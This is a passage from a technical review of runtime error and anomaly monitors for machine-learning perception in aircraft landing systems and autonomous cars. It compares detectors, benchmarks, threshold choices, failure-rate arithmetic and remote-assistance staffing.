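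The table shows the AUC of four of these detectors. In the last two columns, the AUC measures how well a detector ranks correct outputs above wrong ones.

| Detector | Finding new classes | Finding errors, ordinary images and new classes | Finding errors, sketches and new classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.869 | 0.768 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.709 |
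| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.659 | 0.510 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.472 |

In every test, softmax was the best of the nine detectors at finding errors. The best detector for finding new classes beat softmax at that task by less than one percentage point.

Max-Logit, a detector that uses the largest logit directly, was slightly better than softmax at finding new classes (0.805) but worse at finding errors (0.841). Yang and colleagues found that the two methods ranked images of new classes almost identically, but Max-Logit gave more normal scores to familiar images that the classifier had got wrong. This improves results on an OOD test, because those images do belong to the training distribution, but a monitor that accepts them lets errors through.

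Some detectors also react to changes that make no difference to the classifier. Three of the newer detectors rated a photograph of an ostrich as more normal than 99% of the new-class images. When the researchers zoomed in on the photograph, that figure fell to 84% for the energy detector and about 61% for the other two, although the network still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence. The researchers also applied detectors to networks with random parameters, which had not been trained on any images. The detectors still tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones.

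Yang and colleagues cite several other papers that reach the same conclusion about softmax, including a 2023 paper by Averly and Chao on model-specific OOD detection. Li and colleagues criticise classifier scores for measuring uncertainty about the label, but this helps to find errors, because that uncertainty is closely related to the chance of an error.

Softmax was the best of the methods tested, but it is still not good enough. Its AUC of 0.869 means that in about 13% of pairs of one wrong and one correct output, the wrong output gets the better score. The softmax score also cannot catch errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. Both comparisons used image classifiers, so they don't show how the scores would rank for object detectors or language models.

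### Setting the alarm for an unknown threat

An AUC summarises a monitor's performance across all possible thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one. Guérin and colleagues set most of their monitors to the threshold with the best F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires labelled examples of the threat, which engineers seldom have in advance.

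Dang and colleagues measured how much examples of threats help in setting a monitor's threshold. They tested 24 monitors against nine threats, such as blur or a particular kind of adversarial change. For each threat, they set the threshold in four ways, using familiar images alone or adding examples of the threat being tested, of the eight other threats, or of all nine. Adding examples of only the threat being tested gave the best results. But a team that already has such examples would normally use them to train the model, so this method is the least realistic of the four.

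Tuning a monitor on a broad collection of other threats did not prepare it better for an unknown one. Tuning on familiar images alone worked at least as well, provided that the researchers used a measure insensitive to the share of errors. The extra threats ranged from changes the network handled easily to barely visible ones that fooled it, so no single threshold suited them all.

Plain F1 was a poor measure for choosing a threshold. In 116 of 864 experiments it led to a threshold that rejected every image, because the added threats filled many of the tuning sets with errors. If 80% of the outputs in a tuning set are wrong, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.89. The common rule of accepting 95% of correct outputs avoids this, but it did worse than a tuned threshold on measures that balance missed errors against false alarms.

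### Two studies of runway images

Aviation researchers took up these questions in 2026 for systems that help an aircraft land by finding the runway in a camera image. In April, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds of monitor on the same network:

- One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain.
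- An OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected values that were extreme for the training images.
- An OMS monitor drew boxes around the network's internal features. The researchers fitted it only to correct detections, as Guérin's team had recommended.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from the training data. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images, under a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway. Dario and colleagues report the errors caught and the false alarms as shares of all images, which the table converts into recall and precision.

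| Monitor | Images flagged | Recall of errors | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational design domain | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| OMS (internal features) | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three together | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

A monitor that flagged images at random would have a precision of about 20%, the network's error rate. The first two monitors were barely better than this. The OMS monitor caught as many errors as the OOD monitor with fewer than half the false alarms. Dario and colleagues note that the combined gain from the three monitors is nearly the sum of their separate gains, and conclude that the monitors complement each other. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three random monitors with the same flagging rates would together catch more than 42% of the errors. Low precision is less of a fault in the first monitor, because its purpose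 is to enforce the specified conditions, whether or not the network would work outside them.

The researchers then added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the images, and the monitors' ranking changed. With medium defocus blur, the network made errors on 42% of the images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, so it caught all the errors but also discarded all the correct outputs. The OMS monitor did worst under the strongest noise, where the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The monitor flagged 13% of the images and caught only 6% of the errors. A monitor that relies on a network's internal features can evidently fail when the network does. The OOD monitor was also unreliable in milder conditions. In the lightest fog, it flagged 40% of the images and caught 37% of the errors, slightly less than random flagging would.

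Dario and colleagues argue that frequent false alarms on such corrupted images are acceptable because the images are rare in practice, but they judge that the monitors still reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

In the other study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (May 2026), Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues trained a vision transformer to locate the four corners of a runway. They broke down its internal features into 512 recurring components, which they call atoms. The images came from a flight simulator, Google Earth and two satellite sources. The researchers classed an atom as content, such as a runway edge, if it was active about equally often in all four sources, and as style, such as the colours of one satellite source, if it was active mainly in some of them. They acknowledge that this could go wrong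 if the sources share an irrelevant feature. For example, if all four showed only clear skies, an atom for clear sky would count as content.

The monitor checks for atoms that indicate a runway. It treats an image as out of scope by default, and each active runway atom can only raise the probability that the image is in scope. Using 34 of the 512 atoms, it separated images that contained the runway from crops of the same scenes without it, with an AUC of 0.96.

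That is a good result, but for a different question from the one in the April study. Like Guérin's team, Dario and colleagues define the model scope as the inputs on which the model is correct. They also sort monitors by what they observe, so they class the energy and Mahalanobis detectors as OMS monitors. For Valentin and colleagues, an input is in scope if the network's internal features contain the information needed for the task. If the network recognises the runway's edges but places one corner five pixels too far to the left, the image is out of scope for Dario and colleagues but in scope for Valentin and colleagues.

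Valentin and colleagues did not test whether their monitor finds the network's errors on images with a runway, although those errors had a median of 1.9 pixels and an average of 4.4 pixels. They note that errors above two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. The crops without a runway resemble novel classes because they have no correct answer. Even a perfect score on these crops would therefore not show how many errors the monitor catches during an ordinary approach.

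The separation of content from style doesn't measure accuracy either. A second network, trained from scratch, relied on content atoms almost as much as the first (80% compared with 82%), but its median error was 3.2 pixels.

### What speaks for OOD detection

OOD detection has an advantage when errors are hard to collect. A classifier with 99.9% accuracy makes about ten errors on 10,000 test images, too few to measure a monitor's recall precisely. Foreign images are plentiful, and nobody has to label them as errors. Guérin and colleagues argue that counting errors is easy because researchers already have labelled datasets and the model's outputs. This is true of the datasets in their experiments, but less true of a mature system that rarely fails in tests.

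For novel classes, detecting anomalies and finding errors partly coincide. The classifier is bound to be wrong about an input from a novel class, so every such input the detector catches is also an error, and one that might otherwise go unnoticed if the classifier is confident. Yang and colleagues point out that finding new classes is also useful in itself for a team that wants to collect data and extend its model.

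Another argument for OOD detectors is that nobody can list all of a model's errors beforehand. Engineers can measure accuracy on images like those in the test set, but they learn little from this about other kinds of images. An OOD detector can flag images that the test results don't cover. If it rejects a foggy image that the model would have handled correctly, an error-based test counts the rejection as a false alarm. But the engineers couldn't have known in advance that the model would be correct, so rejecting the image was still a reasonable precaution if the system had a safe alternative.

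This argument justifies using an OOD detector to check whether the test results apply to an input. It doesn't show that the detector will find errors on familiar inputs, where the softmax score has found them more reliably. The two can be used in sequence. Dario and colleagues arranged their monitors this way, with one check on the image before the model runs and another on the model's output. Engineers would have to test such a combination on labelled errors to find out how well it works, and include foreign inputs at about the rate they expect in use.

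## From a wrong output to harm

Tests of error monitors usually count every wrong output equally. A monitor that catches 90% of errors could still miss most of the dangerous ones, or catch them too late for the car to react. Relevance weights partly separate harmless errors from dangerous ones, but harm also depends on what the rest of the system does with the error.

### What turns an error into a failure

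Whether a wrong output can contribute to harm depends partly on the task. If a car's model labels a school bus as a lorry, the car can still keep a safe distance, but it may not apply the rule about school bus stop signals. Severity also matters, because hitting a cyclist is far worse than hitting an empty cardboard box, as does exposure, which is how often the car meets the situation. The time left to react determines whether a later, correct output can still help. Other parts of the system may also compensate for the error, for example by keeping track of a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago.

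Suppose a car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 miles. Its camera model misses one in 200 of them for long enough to matter, and a second sensor catches 98% of those. The remaining failures occur once every 10 million miles:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{200}\times 0.02=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

If heavy snow degrades both sensors together, so that the second catches only half of what the camera misses, the figure becomes one in 400,000 miles. The camera model is no worse than before, but the system catches fewer of its errors.

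Repeated observation helps less than it seems to, because successive video frames look alike. A model that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark wall will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later. If the model instead missed pedestrians at random in 1% of frames, the chance of five misses in a row would be one in 10 billion.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, although a safety driver was in the car to correct its errors. The death resulted from a combination of a pedestrian in the road, a failure of immature technology and a lapse by a lone driver. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) argued that none of these should be treated as a surprise. A company that tests on public roads therefore has to show that the driver stays alert, has time to respond and can take control.

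### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise even when no component has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot detect objects through fog. It sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The table gives an example of each.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
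| Known to the developers | A traffic jam that the car handles | A child who may step out from behind a parked car |
| Unknown to the developers | The woman chasing a duck, before Google's car met her and stopped | A stopped school bus, after Waymo's software release of August 2025 and before anyone noticed the fault |

In the school-bus example, the developers knew about the buses but not about the hazardous behaviour. The standard aims to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios by finding the conditions that set off such behaviour, which Rahmani and colleagues call "triggering conditions". Finding one makes the scenario known, but the scenario remains hazardous until the developers change the system or restrict where it drives.

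A detector of unusual images only compares images with training data, so it does not measure whether a scenario is known or hazardous. It would flag fog that the developers know about but have never recorded, and let through photographs of people on the sides of buses, which the developers never thought of.

### Unknown objects and obstacles on the road

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) is a public benchmark that scores the detection of unfamiliar objects and obstacles in separate tracks. In the anomaly track, which has 100 street images, a detector must mark every object that fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, wherever it appears, so an elephant in a field would count. In the obstacle track, which has 327 images, it must mark anything on the road that a car cannot drive over. Objects of known classes are included, so a broken-down car in the lane would count. This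 track excludes everything beside the road and treats odd-looking asphalt as ordinary road.

In practice the tracks are more alike than this. The researchers chose only unfamiliar obstacles, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, so the obstacle track cannot test whether a detector of unfamiliar objects would overlook the broken-down car.

The table compares three methods from the original paper with three recent ones. AP is average precision, and false alarms are the share of ordinary pixels a method flags when it catches 95% of the pixels it should. The recent results come from *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) and *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026).

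| Method | Anomalies: AP | Anomalies: false alarms | Obstacles: AP | Obstacles: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 28.0 | 72.0% | 15.7 | 16.6% |
| Density of features | 37.5 | 70.8% | 0.8 | 46.4% |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 | 15.0% | 85.1 | 0.8% |
| PixOOD | 68.9 | 54.3% | 88.9 | 0.3% |
| LARAD | 96.6 | 2.5% | 90.6 | 0.07% |
| SAFe | 95.9 | 4.1% | 95.5 | 0.04% |

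Precision scores from the two tracks are not directly comparable, because anomalies fill about 14% of the scored pixels in one track and obstacles only about 0.3% in the other. The ranking of methods within each track is more informative. The density method beat softmax at finding anomalies but did far worse on obstacles. Chan and colleagues attribute such results to road surfaces that differ from those in Cityscapes, since unfamiliar asphalt raises the anomaly score without endangering the car.

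Under the most lenient standard, the density method missed 145 of the 388 obstacles, and maximised entropy, which also trains on examples of foreign objects, missed 136. But maximised entropy marked 151 false regions, while the density method marked 10,972, or about 34 per image, so many that a car braking for each one would hardly move.

Five years later, the best methods do well in both tracks, though LARAD leads in one and SAFe in the other. Both use information about where the danger is. SAFe sets the anomaly score to the minimum wherever a separate network recognises road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. This removes the alarm for a drawing on the road surface, but would also remove it for an obstacle that the network mistook for road.

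LARAD addresses objects that are dangerous only in the wrong place. A traffic cone, for example, looks the same at the roadside as it does in the lane, where it is a hazard. Mu and colleagues therefore cut familiar background objects out of Cityscapes images and pasted them onto the road, which gave them over 6,000 training images in which only the object's position is wrong. LARAD does worse than PixOOD on the tiny, isolated obstacles of Lost and Found, with an average precision of 78 compared with 94. Mu and colleagues attribute this to LARAD's reliance on the surrounding layout.

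High scores on this benchmark don't always carry over to other tests. On ISSU, a larger benchmark, the version of SAFe trained on Cityscapes scored 94 for obstacles in still images but 32 for anomalies. Chan and colleagues warn that people may mistake their results for safety guarantees, and say that their images are far from covering every possible anomaly. The benchmark also contains no moving car, so it cannot be used to test whether finding an object would have prevented a collision.

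### Predicting that a car will leave the road

To connect a detector with harm, researchers need a system that can fail. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) used simulated cars, each steered by a neural network from camera images. They point out that a single steering angle is seldom clearly right or wrong, because a car can take the same bend in several ways. They therefore define misbehaviour as the whole system violating its requirements because of the network's outputs. In their tests, they counted collisions and cars leaving the road.

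The SelfOracle detector uses an autoencoder trained on sunny driving. It averages the reconstruction error over several recent frames so that one odd frame does not raise an alarm. It then compares the average with a threshold set from ordinary driving. In one example drive, the error was low in sunshine and rose moderately in light rain, when the car strayed from the middle of the road. In heavy rain at night, the error crossed the threshold and the car left the road.

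In 72 simulations with three driving networks, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the misbehaviours, up to six seconds ahead. It raised false alarms in 1% of the time windows in normal conditions, but much more often in unfamiliar weather. With one driving network and one version of the autoencoder, SelfOracle predicted 149 of 196 failures but also raised 304 false alarms, a precision of 33%. A stricter threshold reduced the false alarms to 183, but also reduced the correct predictions to 107. Most of its alarms were for unusual weather that did not make the car fail.

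*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with methods that measure a driving network's uncertainty. A deep ensemble runs several networks and raises an alarm when their steering angles disagree, much as Jiang and colleagues used disagreement between detectors to find rare vehicles. Monte Carlo dropout gets varied answers from one network by switching off random neurons. ThirdEye, an earlier method, uses maps of which parts of the image influenced the steering.

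The test contained 265 failures. Some happened in extreme or milder bad weather, and others in ordinary sunshine with deliberately faulty driving networks. The first four results columns average over alarms raised one, two and three seconds before a failure.

| Detector | Recall, extreme weather | Recall, milder weather | Recall, faulty networks in sunshine | Precision, all tests | Recall three seconds ahead, all tests |
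| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 100% | 92% | 95% | 79% | 88% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 samples | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% | 83% |
| SelfOracle | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% | 64% |
| ThirdEye | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% | 82% |

SelfOracle detected nearly all the failures in extreme weather but only 57% of those in sunshine, and 41% when the alarm had to come three seconds before the failure. Its autoencoder had learned what sunny roads look like but had no information about the driving network's faults. Tests on single images revealed the same weakness in OOD detectors, but here the result was a car leaving the road.

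The ensembles' figures are probably too favourable. Grewal and colleagues report each detector at the threshold that worked best on these same tests. They also describe the false alarms inconsistently, saying in one place that they counted them in sunny drives and in another that they measured precision in abnormal conditions. If only sunny drives counted, an ensemble that raised the alarm constantly in snow could get a perfect score even if the car handled most of the snow safely. The cars also only had to follow a simulated track at about 30 mph, without making decisions about other traffic.

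### The heavy tail of surprises

Developers can fix each failure they discover on the road, so they might hope to need few alarms. A calculation in Koopman's talk shows when this works. If a fleet meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, it would record about 1,000 surprises in a billion test miles.

If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each occurs once every 100 million miles. The fleet will encounter each kind about ten times, and the chance of missing a given kind is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Once the developers have fixed every kind the fleet encountered, hardly any surprises remain.

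If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs once every 100 billion miles. The share of kinds that the fleet sees during its billion miles is

$$1-e^{-0.01}\approx 1\%$$

Fixing all of these takes about 1,000 successful repairs and removes 1% of the surprises, which raises the distance between them from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Halving the rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles, or more than 600 years at two million miles a week, the pace of Waymo's fleet in autumn 2025.

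In practice, some kinds of surprise are likely to be more common than others. Suppose half of all surprises come from 100 frequent kinds and half from 100,000 rare ones. The first billion miles of testing and repair would then roughly double the distance between surprises, to 2 million miles. The second billion would increase it by only about 1%, so developers who extrapolated from the early progress would greatly overestimate later gains.

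Both worlds produce the same number of surprises in the first billion miles, but the recordings would differ. With 100 kinds, almost every kind would appear more than once. With 100,000, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the Good–Turing estimate would correctly give a 99% chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. A company can therefore check which world it is in if it sorts surprises into kinds sensibly. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide, so the calculation describes a possibility and does not measure real roads.

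One unusual event can affect many cars at once, so a fault may also do its damage before anyone can write a fix. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* compares this to an attack on an unknown security hole. The abstract of Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that vehicles need a way to detect when they encounter a surprise.

### The curse of rarity

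The heavy tail causes trouble because it contains many kinds of unexpected events, but even a single kind is a problem if it is rare. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng described this in 2024 as the curse of rarity. When critical events are scarce, it is hard to learn from them and to measure how often they occur.

Suppose one frame in a million shows a critical event, and training uses batches of 1,000 frames. About 999 batches in 1,000 contain no such event, so nearly every training step ignores it. Estimates from random samples are also noisy. If a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent frames is critical, the relative error in estimating $p$ is typically about

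$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 critical frames, and so 100 million frames in total, most of which show uneventful driving.

Measuring an improvement is just as slow. Suppose one version of the software has a serious crash every 100 million miles on average, and a newer version has one every 200 million. After a billion miles each, the expected numbers of crashes are 10 and 5, but the older version still has about a one in eight chance of having had no more crashes than the newer one.

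Small samples also make it hard to measure how well monitors work. If a monitor warned of nine of the ten serious failures in a test, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Stocco and Calzana used a simulator partly because the public driving recordings they could have used contained no crashes. A simulator can produce hundreds of failures, but only under conditions that somebody chose to simulate.

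### What an alarm needs to improve safety

An alarm helps only if it comes while there is still time to brake. At 30 mph a car covers about 13 metres per second, so a three-second warning gives it 40 metres. Firm braking from that speed on a dry road takes about two seconds. From 60 mph it takes nearly four, so the car would still be moving three seconds after the alarm.

Some detectors are too slow to use while driving. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 30 mph travels about 100 metres in that time. Three quarters of the processing time is spent refining the outlines of objects. In its present form, SAFe is better suited to searching stored recordings for unusual scenes than to driving. By contrast, the ensemble of 50 small steering networks took 18 milliseconds per image.

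The car also needs a safe response to the alarm. Koopman recommends dividing the system into a "doer", which drives and may contain learned functions, and a "checker" made of conventional software. The checker has a simple set of safe conditions and triggers a safety response when the car leaves them. For example, it can enforce a speed limit without analyzing why the doer exceeded it. Keeping the checker simple means excluding some safe conditions, so it will sometimes intervene needlessly. Perception is harder to check. A rule about keeping clear of pedestrians doesn't help if no part of the system has detected the pedestrian, and Koopman's slide shows only question marks in place of a method for checking learned perception.

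Finally, false alarms have to be few enough, and harmless enough. Let $F$ be the rate of failures that would end in a collision, $r$ the share that the detector flags in time, and $s$ the share of those that the fallback prevents. If false alarms occur at rate $A$ and each has a probability $h$ of causing a collision, the new collision rate is

$$F(1-rs)+Ah$$

If a car has 10 such failures per million miles, a timely recall of 80% and a fallback that works 90% of the time, 2.8 collisions would remain without false alarms. But false alarms can also cause collisions, perhaps because the car behind runs into the stopped car. If one needless stop in 10,000 does so, a false alarm every 100 miles adds one collision per million miles, for a total of 3.8, and the detector still makes the car much safer. A false alarm every 10 miles adds ten, for a total of 12.8, and the car would be safer without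 the detector.

Rare targets make such rates hard to achieve. The test data in *ReinSeg* (2026), a study of anomaly detection with lidar, contain about 194 million measured points, of which 87,499 belong to anomalous objects. A detector that caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 42 anomalous points and 989 normal ones per scan. Engineers can filter out many isolated false points by requiring flagged points to form an object or persist over several scans, but each extra scan shortens the warning time.

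### Remote assistance for robotaxis

When a robotaxi's software is unsure, part of the fallback is to send a question to a remote human assistant, who might look at the camera images and say whether a traffic light is red. Koopman argues in his essay on edge cases that robotaxis cannot currently operate without this help, except under very restricted conditions, and that the assistants therefore do safety-critical work.

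The car has to detect when it needs help, which is the job of an anomaly detector or uncertainty score. If the car is confident in a wrong output, it will not request help. The assistant then has to understand the situation, which may depend on events before the call, such as the car passing a "road closed" sign. They also need enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem. Finally, their answer has to be right, because the car usually cannot detect a mistake. In Austin, a Waymo car stopped and requested help, but the assistant wrongly told it that a school bus had no active signals.

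This list is useful for checking whether a proposed detector would have helped in a particular incident. Koopman says that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure at one of the points on it. That is too broad, since a human driver can run into a robotaxi that has done nothing wrong. It is also not very informative, because any error the car makes without asking counts as a failure to ask, whatever caused it.

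A remote assistant cannot prevent a collision that is three seconds away. Koopman estimates that understanding a complicated scene may take tens of seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels about 270 metres in 20 seconds. The car therefore has to slow down or stop by itself first, in a place where waiting is safe, and the assistant can then help it continue.

The number of assistants needed depends on how often the detector raises false alarms. SelfOracle's 1% false-alarm rate applies to windows of about three seconds, which would mean roughly 12 false alarms per hour of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, if each alarm took an assistant 30 seconds, false alarms alone would keep 100 people constantly busy. If there were only one call per car every two hours, about four people would be enough on average.

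An average is a poor guide to staffing, because cars can need help at the same time. Koopman's example is a power cut, which can switch off traffic lights across a city. If all 1,000 cars called at once and ten assistants were on duty, the last car would wait about 50 minutes.
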